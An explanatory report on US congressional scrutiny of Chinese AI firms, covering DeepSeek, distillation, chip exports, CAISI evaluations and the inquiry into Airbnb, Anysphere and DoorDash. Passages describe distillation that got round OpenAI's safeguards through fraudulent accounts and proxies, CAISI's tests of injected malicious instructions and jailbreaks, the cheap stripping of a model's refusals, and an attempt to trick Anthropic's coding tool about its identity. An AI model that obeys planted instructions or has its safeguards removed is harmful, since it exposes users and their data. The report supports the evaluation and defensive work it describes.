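# Congressional and domestic political scrutiny of American engagement with Chinese AI institutions

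## Who scrutinises American contact with Chinese AI institutions, and what counts as contact?

Members of the United States Congress use investigations, hearings, public letters and bills to examine American dealings with Chinese AI companies, universities and research bodies, and to try to restrict some of them. Lawmakers who favour this scrutiny fear that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which rules China and can direct its companies and universities, uses such ties to acquire technology and influence. Critics accept much of this but worry about a chilling effect, meaning that people give up lawful activity because they fear investigation, loss of funding or public attack. They worry most about the effect on technical contact between specialists on how to test, secure and monitor AI systems, because it might prevent an accident that neither country wants.

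Much of the scrutiny comes from a special committee that the House of Representatives set up to examine America's strategic competition with the CCP. Most people in Washington call it the House China committee or the Select Committee.

### The Select Committee

Republicans created the committee when they took control of the House in January 2023. AIP's *House Select Committee on the Strategic Competition* notes that the committee's remit has included research security, the rules and practices meant to keep foreign governments from exploiting American research. On the day of the vote, Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who became its first chairman, cited George Kennan, the diplomat who in 1946 called the Soviet threat the greatest task American diplomacy had faced. Gallagher (2023), in *Select Committee on the Strategic Competition*, argued that the CCP was an even greater test, partly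 because the American economy was so entangled with China's. The Soviet Union had few American business partners or joint laboratories to investigate. Gallagher saw the ties with China as part of the danger, which helps explain why the committee spends so much of its time on Americans.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 11* (2023) established the committee with narrow powers. The committee may investigate, hold hearings and recommend policy, but it has no legislative jurisdiction, so it cannot amend a bill or vote to send one to the House floor. When it adopts a legislative proposal, it has 30 days to send the text to the relevant standing committee, the permanent committee responsible for the subject, which need not act on it.

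The House changed the committee's mandate when it renewed the committee in January 2025. The original task was to investigate the "status" of the CCP's progress and its competition with the United States. The new task is to recommend ways of "countering the economic, technological, security, and ideological threats" that the party poses to the United States and its allies, according to the Congressional Research Service report *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (Hudiburg, 2025). The new wording assumes that the party is a threat, which the original left open. The Speaker of the House, who leads the majority party, picks the chair and may appoint up to 24 members, eleven of them in consultation with the minority leader.

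The committee's power is to investigate and publish what it finds. Under the House Select Committee on China's *Rules of the Select Committee*, the chair alone can issue a subpoena, a binding order to testify or hand over documents, without a vote of the members. A formal committee report needs a majority vote, and dissenters get at least two business days to file their own views. The rules set no procedure for letters, so the chair can write to a company or a university president and publish the letter at once. The chair appoints and directs the staff, who do much of the investigating. The ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, has a separate staff and can call at least one witness at each hearing.

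A witness from outside government must disclose, as far as practicable, certain foreign funding of any organisation that pays the witness more than $10,000 a year. The rule covers any payment, grant or contribution in kind that the organisation received in the past five years from an agent of a "foreign adversary", a category that includes China. "Agent" includes any entity that the Chinese government directs, controls or influences. A professor whose university runs a laboratory with a Chinese state university would probably have something to disclose before testifying about AI.

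The committee has done a lot with these modest formal powers. ChinaFile's *The Committee that Ended the Age of Engagement?* (2024) credited it with warning Wall Street and Silicon Valley to police their own investments in China, and with getting the Department of Homeland Security to step up inspections of small packages, both without passing a law. It has also shaped laws that other committees carried, most famously the act that would have forced TikTok out of the American market unless its Chinese owner sold it. It has worked the same way on AI, publishing a 2025 report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek and sending letters that ask American firms why they build on Chinese models. The letters cannot compel a firm to change course, but the firm may decide that the Chinese connection isn't worth the publicity.

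### The committees that can move a bill

To turn a recommendation into law the Select Committee needs at least one of the following bodies:

- The House Foreign Affairs Committee handles export controls, the rules on which chips and other technologies American firms may sell abroad. It also oversees the State Department, so both AI trade and AI diplomacy fall to it. In the Senate, export controls belong to the Banking Committee.
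- The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee oversees civilian federal research, including the government's own AI testers.
- The House Education and Workforce Committee deals with universities and the law under which they report foreign gifts and contracts.
- The House Homeland Security Committee covers civilian cybersecurity. It was the Select Committee's partner in a 2026 investigation of Chinese AI models.
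- The Armed Services Committees of both chambers write the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law. Members attach many China measures to it because Congress passes it every year.
- The Appropriations Committees write the spending laws and can add a rider, a condition that forbids an agency to use its money for a stated purpose. A short rider can end a programme that no other law touches.

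Congress set up the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000. Congressional leaders appoint its twelve commissioners, who are outside experts. The commissioners hold hearings and publish an annual report with recommendations, but they have no vote in Congress.

### The American officials

The executive-branch office closest to technical contact is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 guide to who would have to take part in AI talks with China, describes CAISI as the government office with the most expertise in testing advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have voluntarily agreed to let CAISI evaluate their systems,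 but it does not license models and cannot stop a release.

CAISI is also politically exposed. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the administration. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its model evaluations while the government carried out a new executive order. CAISI has assessed Chinese models as well as American ones, and Asia Society argues that the expertise that would make it useful in talks with Chinese specialists also ties it to contested American judgements of Chinese companies. CAISI therefore has reasons to be cautious about meeting Chinese counterparts even if no member of Congress has written to it.

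The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president and coordinates science policy across agencies, but does not test models. Under its director, Michael Kratsios, it has mostly promoted AI and helped draft the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. The office matters because White House policy on research and international cooperation shapes what scientists elsewhere in the government feel free to do.

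### The Chinese institutions

China has no direct equivalent of CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presents itself abroad as the counterpart. It began work in February 2025 with an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. Its Chinese name translates more closely as the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, and "network" is the better description. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews, describes a coalition of existing institutions whose main job is to represent China in international discussions and advise the government. CnAISDA does not appear to test models itself.

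Several members of CnAISDA, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, have run safety evaluations. Some resemble Western tests, such as checking whether a model will help a user make dangerous chemicals. Others check for output that the Chinese government considers harmful to the national image. Singer and colleagues say the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. An American who discusses "safety testing" with CnAISDA may therefore be discussing two rather different activities.

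CnAISDA's leaders say that it has government backing. Singer and colleagues find the claim credible but say the exact relationship is unclear. Its well-connected figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The member most likely to trouble an American lawmaker is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which answers to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The centre has little background in AI safety, and one of its units works with the arms industry, where it says it helps to convert the products of "military-civilian innovation". That language fits military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian research and industry serve its armed forces. Singer and colleagues suspect that the centre is in the network either to provide administrative support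 or to represent industrial development alongside the safety specialists.

Tsinghua University in Beijing is the hub, and CnAISDA's listed address and telephone number are both there. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) works more on policy than on engineering. Its dean, Xue Lan, is also a leading figure in CnAISDA and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Tsinghua is a state university, and Chinese academics of Xue's standing often pass policy ideas to the leadership. Anyone who hopes to influence Beijing therefore has good reason to talk to Xue, but it is hard to treat such a conversation as purely private.

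The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is separate from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, though the two are easily confused. The institute's head, Zeng Yi, is a scientist who has spent most of his career at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research organisation. None of these institutions is as independent of the Chinese state as a private American university is of the US government. Their ties to the state range from being a unit inside a ministry to having a professor with access to the cabinet.

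### Four kinds of contact

"Engagement" with Chinese AI covers at least four activities, which differ in what passes between the two sides. Lawmakers and their critics often speak of them as one.

Many of the Chinese models that American companies use are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run the models on their own machines. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on China and the Homeland Security Committee wrote to Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, as they opened an investigation into Chinese models inside American products. The Select Committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) presented their findings in November. The committees examined the models' training data and possible distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to acquire some of its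 abilities. They also examined whether American policy left companies to choose between expensive domestic models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. These questions concern security and market share, and a firm can download an open-weight model without communicating with its developers.

Joint academic research is closer to what most people mean by contact. The Tsinghua-Berkeley Shenzhen Institute, which the University of California, Berkeley, and Tsinghua founded in the 2010s, brought faculty and graduate students from both universities into shared programmes. Research security rules exist mainly for arrangements like this, in which knowledge moves in both directions over years, much of it in people's heads.

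Experts also meet without government negotiators, and diplomats call such meetings a Track II dialogue when they are regular and private. A more public example took place on Capitol Hill at the end of April 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a discussion of existential risk from AI. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi spoke alongside Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. According to *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua University's I-AIIG, Xue proposed "safe zones" in which American and Chinese researchers could work together on safety technology and shared monitoring of risks. The safe zones would go much further than the panel's public exchange of arguments, because joint technical work can involve sharing methods and test results.

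The fourth kind, technical exchange between governments, hardly exists yet. The nearest precedent is a meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and a regional department of the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. Asia Society blames the channel's collapse after the change of administration mainly on its being run by generalist diplomats, without the institutions that understood the models. The Trump-Xi summit of May 2026 led to a new round of government talks, and CAISI would be the obvious source of American expertise if those talks become technical.

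An argument that holds for one of these may not hold for another. Evidence that a Chinese chatbot sends user data to China has little bearing on whether two governments should compare methods for detecting a dangerous model. Likewise, a harmless panel discussion does not show that a joint laboratory is safe.

### What changes in January 2027

Republicans still run the Select Committee, with John Moolenaar of Michigan as chairman. The top Democrat is Ro Khanna of California, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley. He took over from Raja Krishnamoorthi in January 2026 (Northey, *Khanna becomes top Dem on minerals-focused China panel*, 2026). ABC News reported on 3 November 2026 that Democrats had won the House (*Democrats take the House*, 2026), so Republican control of the committee will end when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, probably with Hakeem Jeffries of New York as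 Speaker.

The Select Committee exists under an order that expires with each Congress, so the new majority must renew it in the rules package that the House adopts at the start of the session. Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, is lobbying for renewal. In remarks published as *Moolenaar Speaks at Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), he attributed the committee's success to bipartisanship and noted that Jeffries had supported it from the beginning. He also said that "the CCP would just love dialogue dialogue dialogue" while carrying on as before, a view of talks with Beijing that many of his colleagues share.

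Some Democrats, including Gregory Meeks of New York, who is set to chair Foreign Affairs, are trying to bring the China Select Committee under that committee, as Newtalk reported in *民主黨重掌美國會 前白宮官員提5大建議籲保留美中委員會* (2026). Rush Doshi, a China official in the Biden White House, and Michael Wessel, an original member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argue against this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee*. They concede that the committee overlaps with others, but want to keep it because each standing committee sees only its own part of China policy. They would also give it new priorities, including a "realistic approach to cooperation", because they believe problems such as AI cannot be solved without China. A committee with that mandate might ask why there is so little technical contact, which the present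 one has had little reason to do.

Democratic control is unlikely to mean less scrutiny overall. In February Meeks and a colleague, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, accused the Trump administration of "sacrificing America’s national and economic security" to steady relations with Beijing (*Shelving China actions harms US national security, House Democrats say*, 2026, reproduced by Kamlager-Dove's office). Jeffries wants strict export controls in this year's NDAA (Parks, *Jeffries wants NDAA to include ‘ironclad export control’ with Jensen Huang back*, 2026). Early in December the Foreign Affairs and Select Committees questioned Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, behind closed doors. Meeks told ABC News that the investigation would continue next year (*‘This is only the beginning’*, 2026). The investigation covers chip sales and the administration's part in approving them. Democrats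 have so far shown much more interest in those sales than in who attends safety workshops with Tsinghua.

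## What did the House China committee conclude about DeepSeek, and how good is the evidence?

DeepSeek is an AI developer in Hangzhou, China. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded the investment firm High-Flyer, which provided DeepSeek's early funding and access to a large computing cluster. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American models, although DeepSeek had said that training the model R1 was built on cost only $5.6 million.

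On 16 April 2025 the Select Committee published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a short report that called the company a "profound threat" to American security. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, then the ranking member, released it together, with a press release headed *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (House Select Committee on China, 2025). The committee made four main claims:

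- DeepSeek's app sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure with ties to China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company.
- DeepSeek alters its answers to suit the Chinese Communist Party, as Chinese law requires.
- DeepSeek very probably distilled American models to build its own.
- DeepSeek appears to use tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that the United States restricts.

The committee did little testing of its own. Its endnotes mostly cite news reports, security companies' research and public documents. The committee also used some corporate records and private statements from American AI companies, and those statements matter most for the claim about distillation.

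### Where the data goes

DeepSeek's own app and website send whatever a person types to servers in China. The company's privacy policy, which the committee cited, discloses this. The app also collects device details and typing patterns. This part of the finding is well supported, though "covertly" is an odd word for the press release to use about a practice the company discloses.

The evidence for a link to China Mobile is weaker. The cybersecurity firm Feroot Security found code in DeepSeek's web login page that connects it to China Mobile. The Federal Communications Commission refused China Mobile entry to the American market in 2019, and the Pentagon lists it as a Chinese military company, so any connection is a reasonable concern. But the committee conceded in the same passage that the extent of any transmission was unconfirmed. Feroot found a route that data could take, but the committee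 cited nobody who had seen Americans' data sent that way. The committee's point about encryption has stronger support, because researchers found the mobile app sending data unprotected and others can repeat that test.

The committee also did not show that Chinese officials read the data. It relied on Chinese laws that compel companies to share data with the authorities. In June 2025 an unnamed American official went further and alleged that DeepSeek was already passing user information to Beijing's surveillance apparatus, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek aids China’s military and evaded export controls, US official says*. The allegation may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

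All of this concerns DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, a very large file of numbers that an American company can download and run on a server in Virginia. A customer's question then travels to Virginia and back. The weights cannot send anything to Hangzhou by themselves. Other software on the server would have to do that, and the American company controls that software. The federal testers at CAISI rely on this arrangement. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from another Chinese developer, they downloaded the weights, ran them on their own cloud servers and never queried the developer's service.

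A downloaded model keeps its learned behaviour, so it may still repeat the Party's line or write insecure code. It may also obey a malicious instruction hidden in an email, which could make it leak customer records if it has access to them. Running the model on an American server doesn't fix these problems, but it does reduce the risk of data reaching China, a distinction the Select Committee came to accept. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), an account of the committee's later joint report, reports the lawmakers' concession that users' data is much less likely to reach China directly when the model runs on American servers.

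### What the 85% figure measures

Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI models, put a set of politically sensitive questions to DeepSeek in January 2025 and counted 1,156 that it censored. The Select Committee took its figure of 85% from this test. In the body of its report, the committee correctly limited the figure to topics that the Party considers sensitive, saying that DeepSeek altered or suppressed its answers in 85% of those cases. In the press release, it dropped that condition and said that "more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses" were manipulated to suppress such content, which would include responses on subjects unrelated to politics. *US Officials Claim DeepSeek AI App Is 'Designed To Spy on Americans'* (Johnivan, 2025) tied the figure to subjects such as human rights, which is closer to what Promptfoo measured.

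Drawing on reporting by *Wired*, the committee said that a filter in DeepSeek's app erases some answers before the user sees them, and that training has given the model biases. Running the weights on one's own server removes the filter but not the biases.

CAISI has also found the biases in separate tests. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, the company's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as the American models did. Two months later CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing developer Moonshot AI, politically charged questions in several languages. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. DeepSeek's R1-0528, an update of R1 and the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested, scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese.

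CAISI measured how often models endorsed a talking point, while Promptfoo measured how often they refused to answer, so CAISI's percentages do not correct Promptfoo's. CAISI's results do suggest that an American business using a Chinese model in English, for work unrelated to Taiwan or Tiananmen, will meet far less political distortion than the press release implied. The committee was right that the distortion exists and that Chinese law requires it.

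### Distillation

Distillation goes roughly like this:

1. A developer writes a large number of prompts covering the skills it wants, such as programming tasks or mathematics problems.
2. It sends the prompts to a stronger model, the "teacher", and records the answers. It also records the teacher's reasoning if it can get it, because worked solutions teach more than bare results.
3. It throws away the bad answers, often by asking a model to grade them.
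4. It trains its own model, the "student", on what is left. For each prompt, the training adjusts the student's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each successive word of the teacher's answer.

The student model learns to imitate the teacher in the areas the prompts covered, but it never receives the teacher's parameters and may be much weaker in other areas. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones without objection. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms.

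The owner of a teacher model can look for signs of distillation in its own traffic and in the finished student model. Suspicious traffic includes a new account that runs at its maximum from the first hour, a personal subscription used as heavily as a whole team would use it, or a group of accounts sending similar prompts. The student may share the teacher's phrasing or patterns of reasoning, but this resemblance is weaker evidence because the web has been full of AI-written text since 2022, and a model can pick up another model's style from ordinary web pages.

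The Select Committee concluded that it was "highly likely" DeepSeek had used distillation. OpenAI told the committee in writing that DeepSeek employees had got around safeguards to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models, and had used the models to grade answers and filter training data. OpenAI also said that R1's reasoning structures and phrasing matched its own models' behaviour. The committee also said that DeepSeek staff had used aliases and bought dozens of accounts through international banking channels.

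That was a reasonable judgement, but it relied on information from companies that compete with DeepSeek, and the committee did not publish the account records, so no one else can test it. The committee also called the distillation unlawful, although the only rule it quoted was a clause in OpenAI's terms of use. DeepSeek's researchers denied the central charge when *Nature* published their paper on R1 that September. They told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They accepted that its base model, trained on web pages, would have taken in any AI-written text on them. Their response answers the evidence based on R1's resemblance to OpenAI's models fairly well, but it does not explain the accounts.

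The evidence grew considerably in 2026. In February, OpenAI sent the Select Committee more detail on DeepSeek's methods, and Anthropic disclosed that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to Just Security. Google described an attack on its Gemini model that used 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a heavy user might reach in a few weeks, so detecting the pattern presumably requires comparing thousands of accounts.

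In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo accusing entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He doubted that the gains would last, since developers that rely on distillation would be in trouble once American companies got better at blocking it (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The memo named no companies and announced no sanctions, and the Chinese Embassy called the allegations baseless (Particle News, *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distillation to Copy US AI Models*). Lawfare's writers doubted that the administration's plan would worry Chinese laboratories much.

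The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI did name companies in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. They described a grey market of "transfer stations" (proxy services that hide where a request comes from) and software that switches to another route when an American company blocks one. They said MiniMax had also tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

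This evidence is much better than what the Select Committee had in 2025, because three agencies with their own sources support it, but it has flaws. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and an earlier model, V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Neither can have helped to make the R1 that came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions, but they did not say so. Their list for Moonshot AI also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI releases publicly.

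The larger problem is that the agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "core" of Chinese AI development rather than a supplement to it. The scale shows that Chinese developers value the data, but not how good their models would have been without it. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the data. It is safe to say that DeepSeek and others distilled American models in breach of the terms, and that this saved them time and money, but how much of R1's quality came from distillation is still unknown.

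None of these campaigns depended on scientific exchange with Americans. DeepSeek needed accounts, and it could buy them.

### Sixty thousand chips

The figure of 60,000 Nvidia chips is an estimate from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, and the committee presented it as an estimate. The committee also wrote that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips that were "currently restricted" from export to China. Washington tightened the rules in stages, so a chip that was illegal to export in April 2025 might have been legal when DeepSeek got it.

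| Nvidia chip | SemiAnalysis estimate | Period of unrestricted sale to China, up to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until autumn 2022 |
| H100 | 10,000 | None |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until autumn 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Until April 2025 |

Half of the total are H20s, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. The government restricted it the same week the committee published its report, and Nvidia expected the restriction to cost it $5.5 billion that quarter, as Tech Policy Press' *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* noted. The committee itself recommended controls that would cover the H20, which implies that the existing ones did not. The 10,000 A100s match the cluster that High-Flyer built before the first controls. That leaves the H100s, a sixth of the total, and any other chips that arrived after controls on them took effect. DeepSeek could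 hardly have acquired these without somebody breaking the rules.

As evidence of smuggling, the committee cited a case in Singapore, where authorities had charged three people. It described the case as one about illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, but the Reuters story it cited reported only a fraud case that the media had linked to Nvidia chips. The committee also noted that Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue had risen while China's fell, and that Nvidia shipped very little to Singapore itself. Nvidia replied that it followed the government's rules exactly, and that the Singapore figures showed where it had billed customers rather than where the chips went. The revenue figures fit either explanation, so they are weak evidence of smuggling.

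The committee sent Nvidia a formal letter demanding details of its sales in China and Southeast Asia, and its interest in how China obtains chips has continued beyond the DeepSeek case. *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, a later investigation, alleges that China acquires chips through both legal purchases and sophisticated smuggling networks (summarised in ChinaTechNews, *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud*, 2026). The closed-door questioning of Nvidia's chief executive in December 2026 continued that line of inquiry.

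If smuggling is common, that supports the committee's case for better enforcement, but it doesn't show that enforcement would keep China from building strong models. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that export controls can still help the United States but "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts. It also argues that the controls will fail if the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC produce a viable substitute for Nvidia's chips.

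### Is China three months behind?

*DeepSeek Unmasked* opens with a quotation from an unnamed "U.S. AI Executive", who dismissed talk of an 18-month American lead and said it was "closer to three months". The committee did not explain how the executive arrived at the number or which abilities it covered. An anonymous American AI executive is not an ideal judge of the gap, because such executives often want Washington to take Chinese competition more seriously.

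CAISI has since tried to measure it. Its first attempt, summarised in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

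DeepSeek did worst on security. CAISI ran the models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email, and planted malicious instructions in material the agents would read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow those instructions. The same model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, when CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals.

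Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The evaluation was part of the president's plan for winning the AI race, so readers might suspect that CAISI had a motive to favor American models. Its later work is more reassuring because it includes results favorable to the Chinese models.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. The method comes from the statistics of school exams. Each model *i* has an ability θ*i* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*j*, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θ*i* − δ*j*), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI fitted the abilities to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then estimated when American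 models had reached V4's level. V4 scored 800 on the resulting scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 roughly 14 times V4's odds of success on a typical task.

V4's results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. It also did well on CAISI's mathematics tests, scoring 97% on one where GPT-5.5 scored 100%. But on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private so that no developer can train on it, V4 scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which guards against picking ones on which Chinese models do badly, but outsiders cannot rerun the private tests.

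In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model at similar performance. Within a year, DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

By the summer of 2026, the gap between Chinese and American models was smaller in some fields. Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI judged its general abilities similar to those of an American model from December 2025 and its cyber abilities similar to those of one from February 2026, which are lags of about six and four months. GLM-5.2 also resisted every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried, so DeepSeek's weakness to such attacks in 2025 was not an inevitable feature of Chinese models. But GLM-5.2 was less resistant than closed American models to attacks that CAISI tailored to each model.

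CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test on 41 real software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on about 20. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

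By these measurements, the executive's three-month figure was too low for Chinese models in general. It looks more accurate for cybersecurity in 2026, though CAISI's results cannot show whether it was right in April 2025. The results also provide no evidence about user data, distillation or chips, because CAISI tests what a model does, not how its maker built it.

### The inquiry into American companies that use Chinese models

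In 2025 the Select Committee worried mainly about Americans using a Chinese chatbot. By 2026 American companies were building products on Chinese open-weight models, often without their customers knowing. The House Homeland Security Committee held a hearing on Chinese AI and robotics on 17 March, where witnesses warned about surveillance through technology from "adversary-controlled" suppliers. On 29 April the two committees wrote to the holiday-rental company Airbnb and to Anysphere, the maker of Cursor.

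The announcement, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), accused both companies of threatening critical infrastructure by building on "Chinese Communist AI models". The letter to Airbnb, from the House Homeland Security Committee and House China Select Committee (2026), cited better evidence than that language might suggest, including CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek. It also cited research by the security firm CrowdStrike that found DeepSeek's model wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects.

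*House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reported that the committees asked the companies why they had chosen Chinese models and what they had said to the developers. An engineer might hesitate to send a Chinese developer a useful email, such as one about a security flaw, if a congressional committee could ask for it.

The chairmen had softened a little by July, when they wrote to the delivery company DoorDash. They recognised in *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) that companies choose Chinese models because the models are capable, cheap and easy to adapt. All three companies supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff.

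The committees released their joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November, with a foreword by Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino of New York, the Republican chairman of the Homeland Security Committee. The most original part of the report is what the committees learned from the companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. The models power an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot AI, and the public found out only when an independent developer recognised the base model. DoorDash had made significant use of 25 Chinese model families. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

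The chairmen compared all this to Huawei, the Chinese company whose cheap equipment spread through rural American telephone networks until Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. In the foreword to the report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they argued that AI models will be worse, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside another product. Anysphere's case supports this argument, since its customers could not have known what they were using. DoorDash's case supports the rest of the comparison less well, because it suggests that many models can be replaced much faster than a network of radio towers. The company told the committees that replacing one deeply embedded model could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

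The committees also reported that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one company may download the same file many times while another downloads it once and serves millions of people. The committees admitted that use is hard to track. They had better evidence that the United States lacks a good alternative. In the latest independent ranking they consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

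Some of the military evidence is weaker than it seems. The committees found a Chinese military tender for a cyber training facility that required DeepSeek's model, and a separate military project that wanted models from four Chinese developers on a network with no internet connection. They noted that big American companies use some of the same model families. This evidence shows that the Chinese armed forces find the models useful and expect them to work without any contact with the developers. The models' ability to run without that contact also protects Airbnb's data.

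The most serious risk in the report is that criminals can download Chinese models capable of cyberattacks, whether or not American companies such as DoorDash use them. In September 2026 an American developer found that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, at about the level of Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to the committees, the Zhipu model's safeguards originally refused about 95% of harmful requests, and reducing that to between 3% and 6% cost an estimated $4,400. The chairmen also cited public reports that an attacker had breached several large South Korean banks with a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Only the developer can decide to withhold a model's weights, so American officials who want to influence that decision would have to speak to the developer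 or to the Chinese government.

The committees' 12 recommendations deal mostly with the American side:

- They want a national effort to build competitive American open-weight models.
- They propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from.
- They would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure.
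- They want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically and to impose costs on developers that distil American models illicitly.

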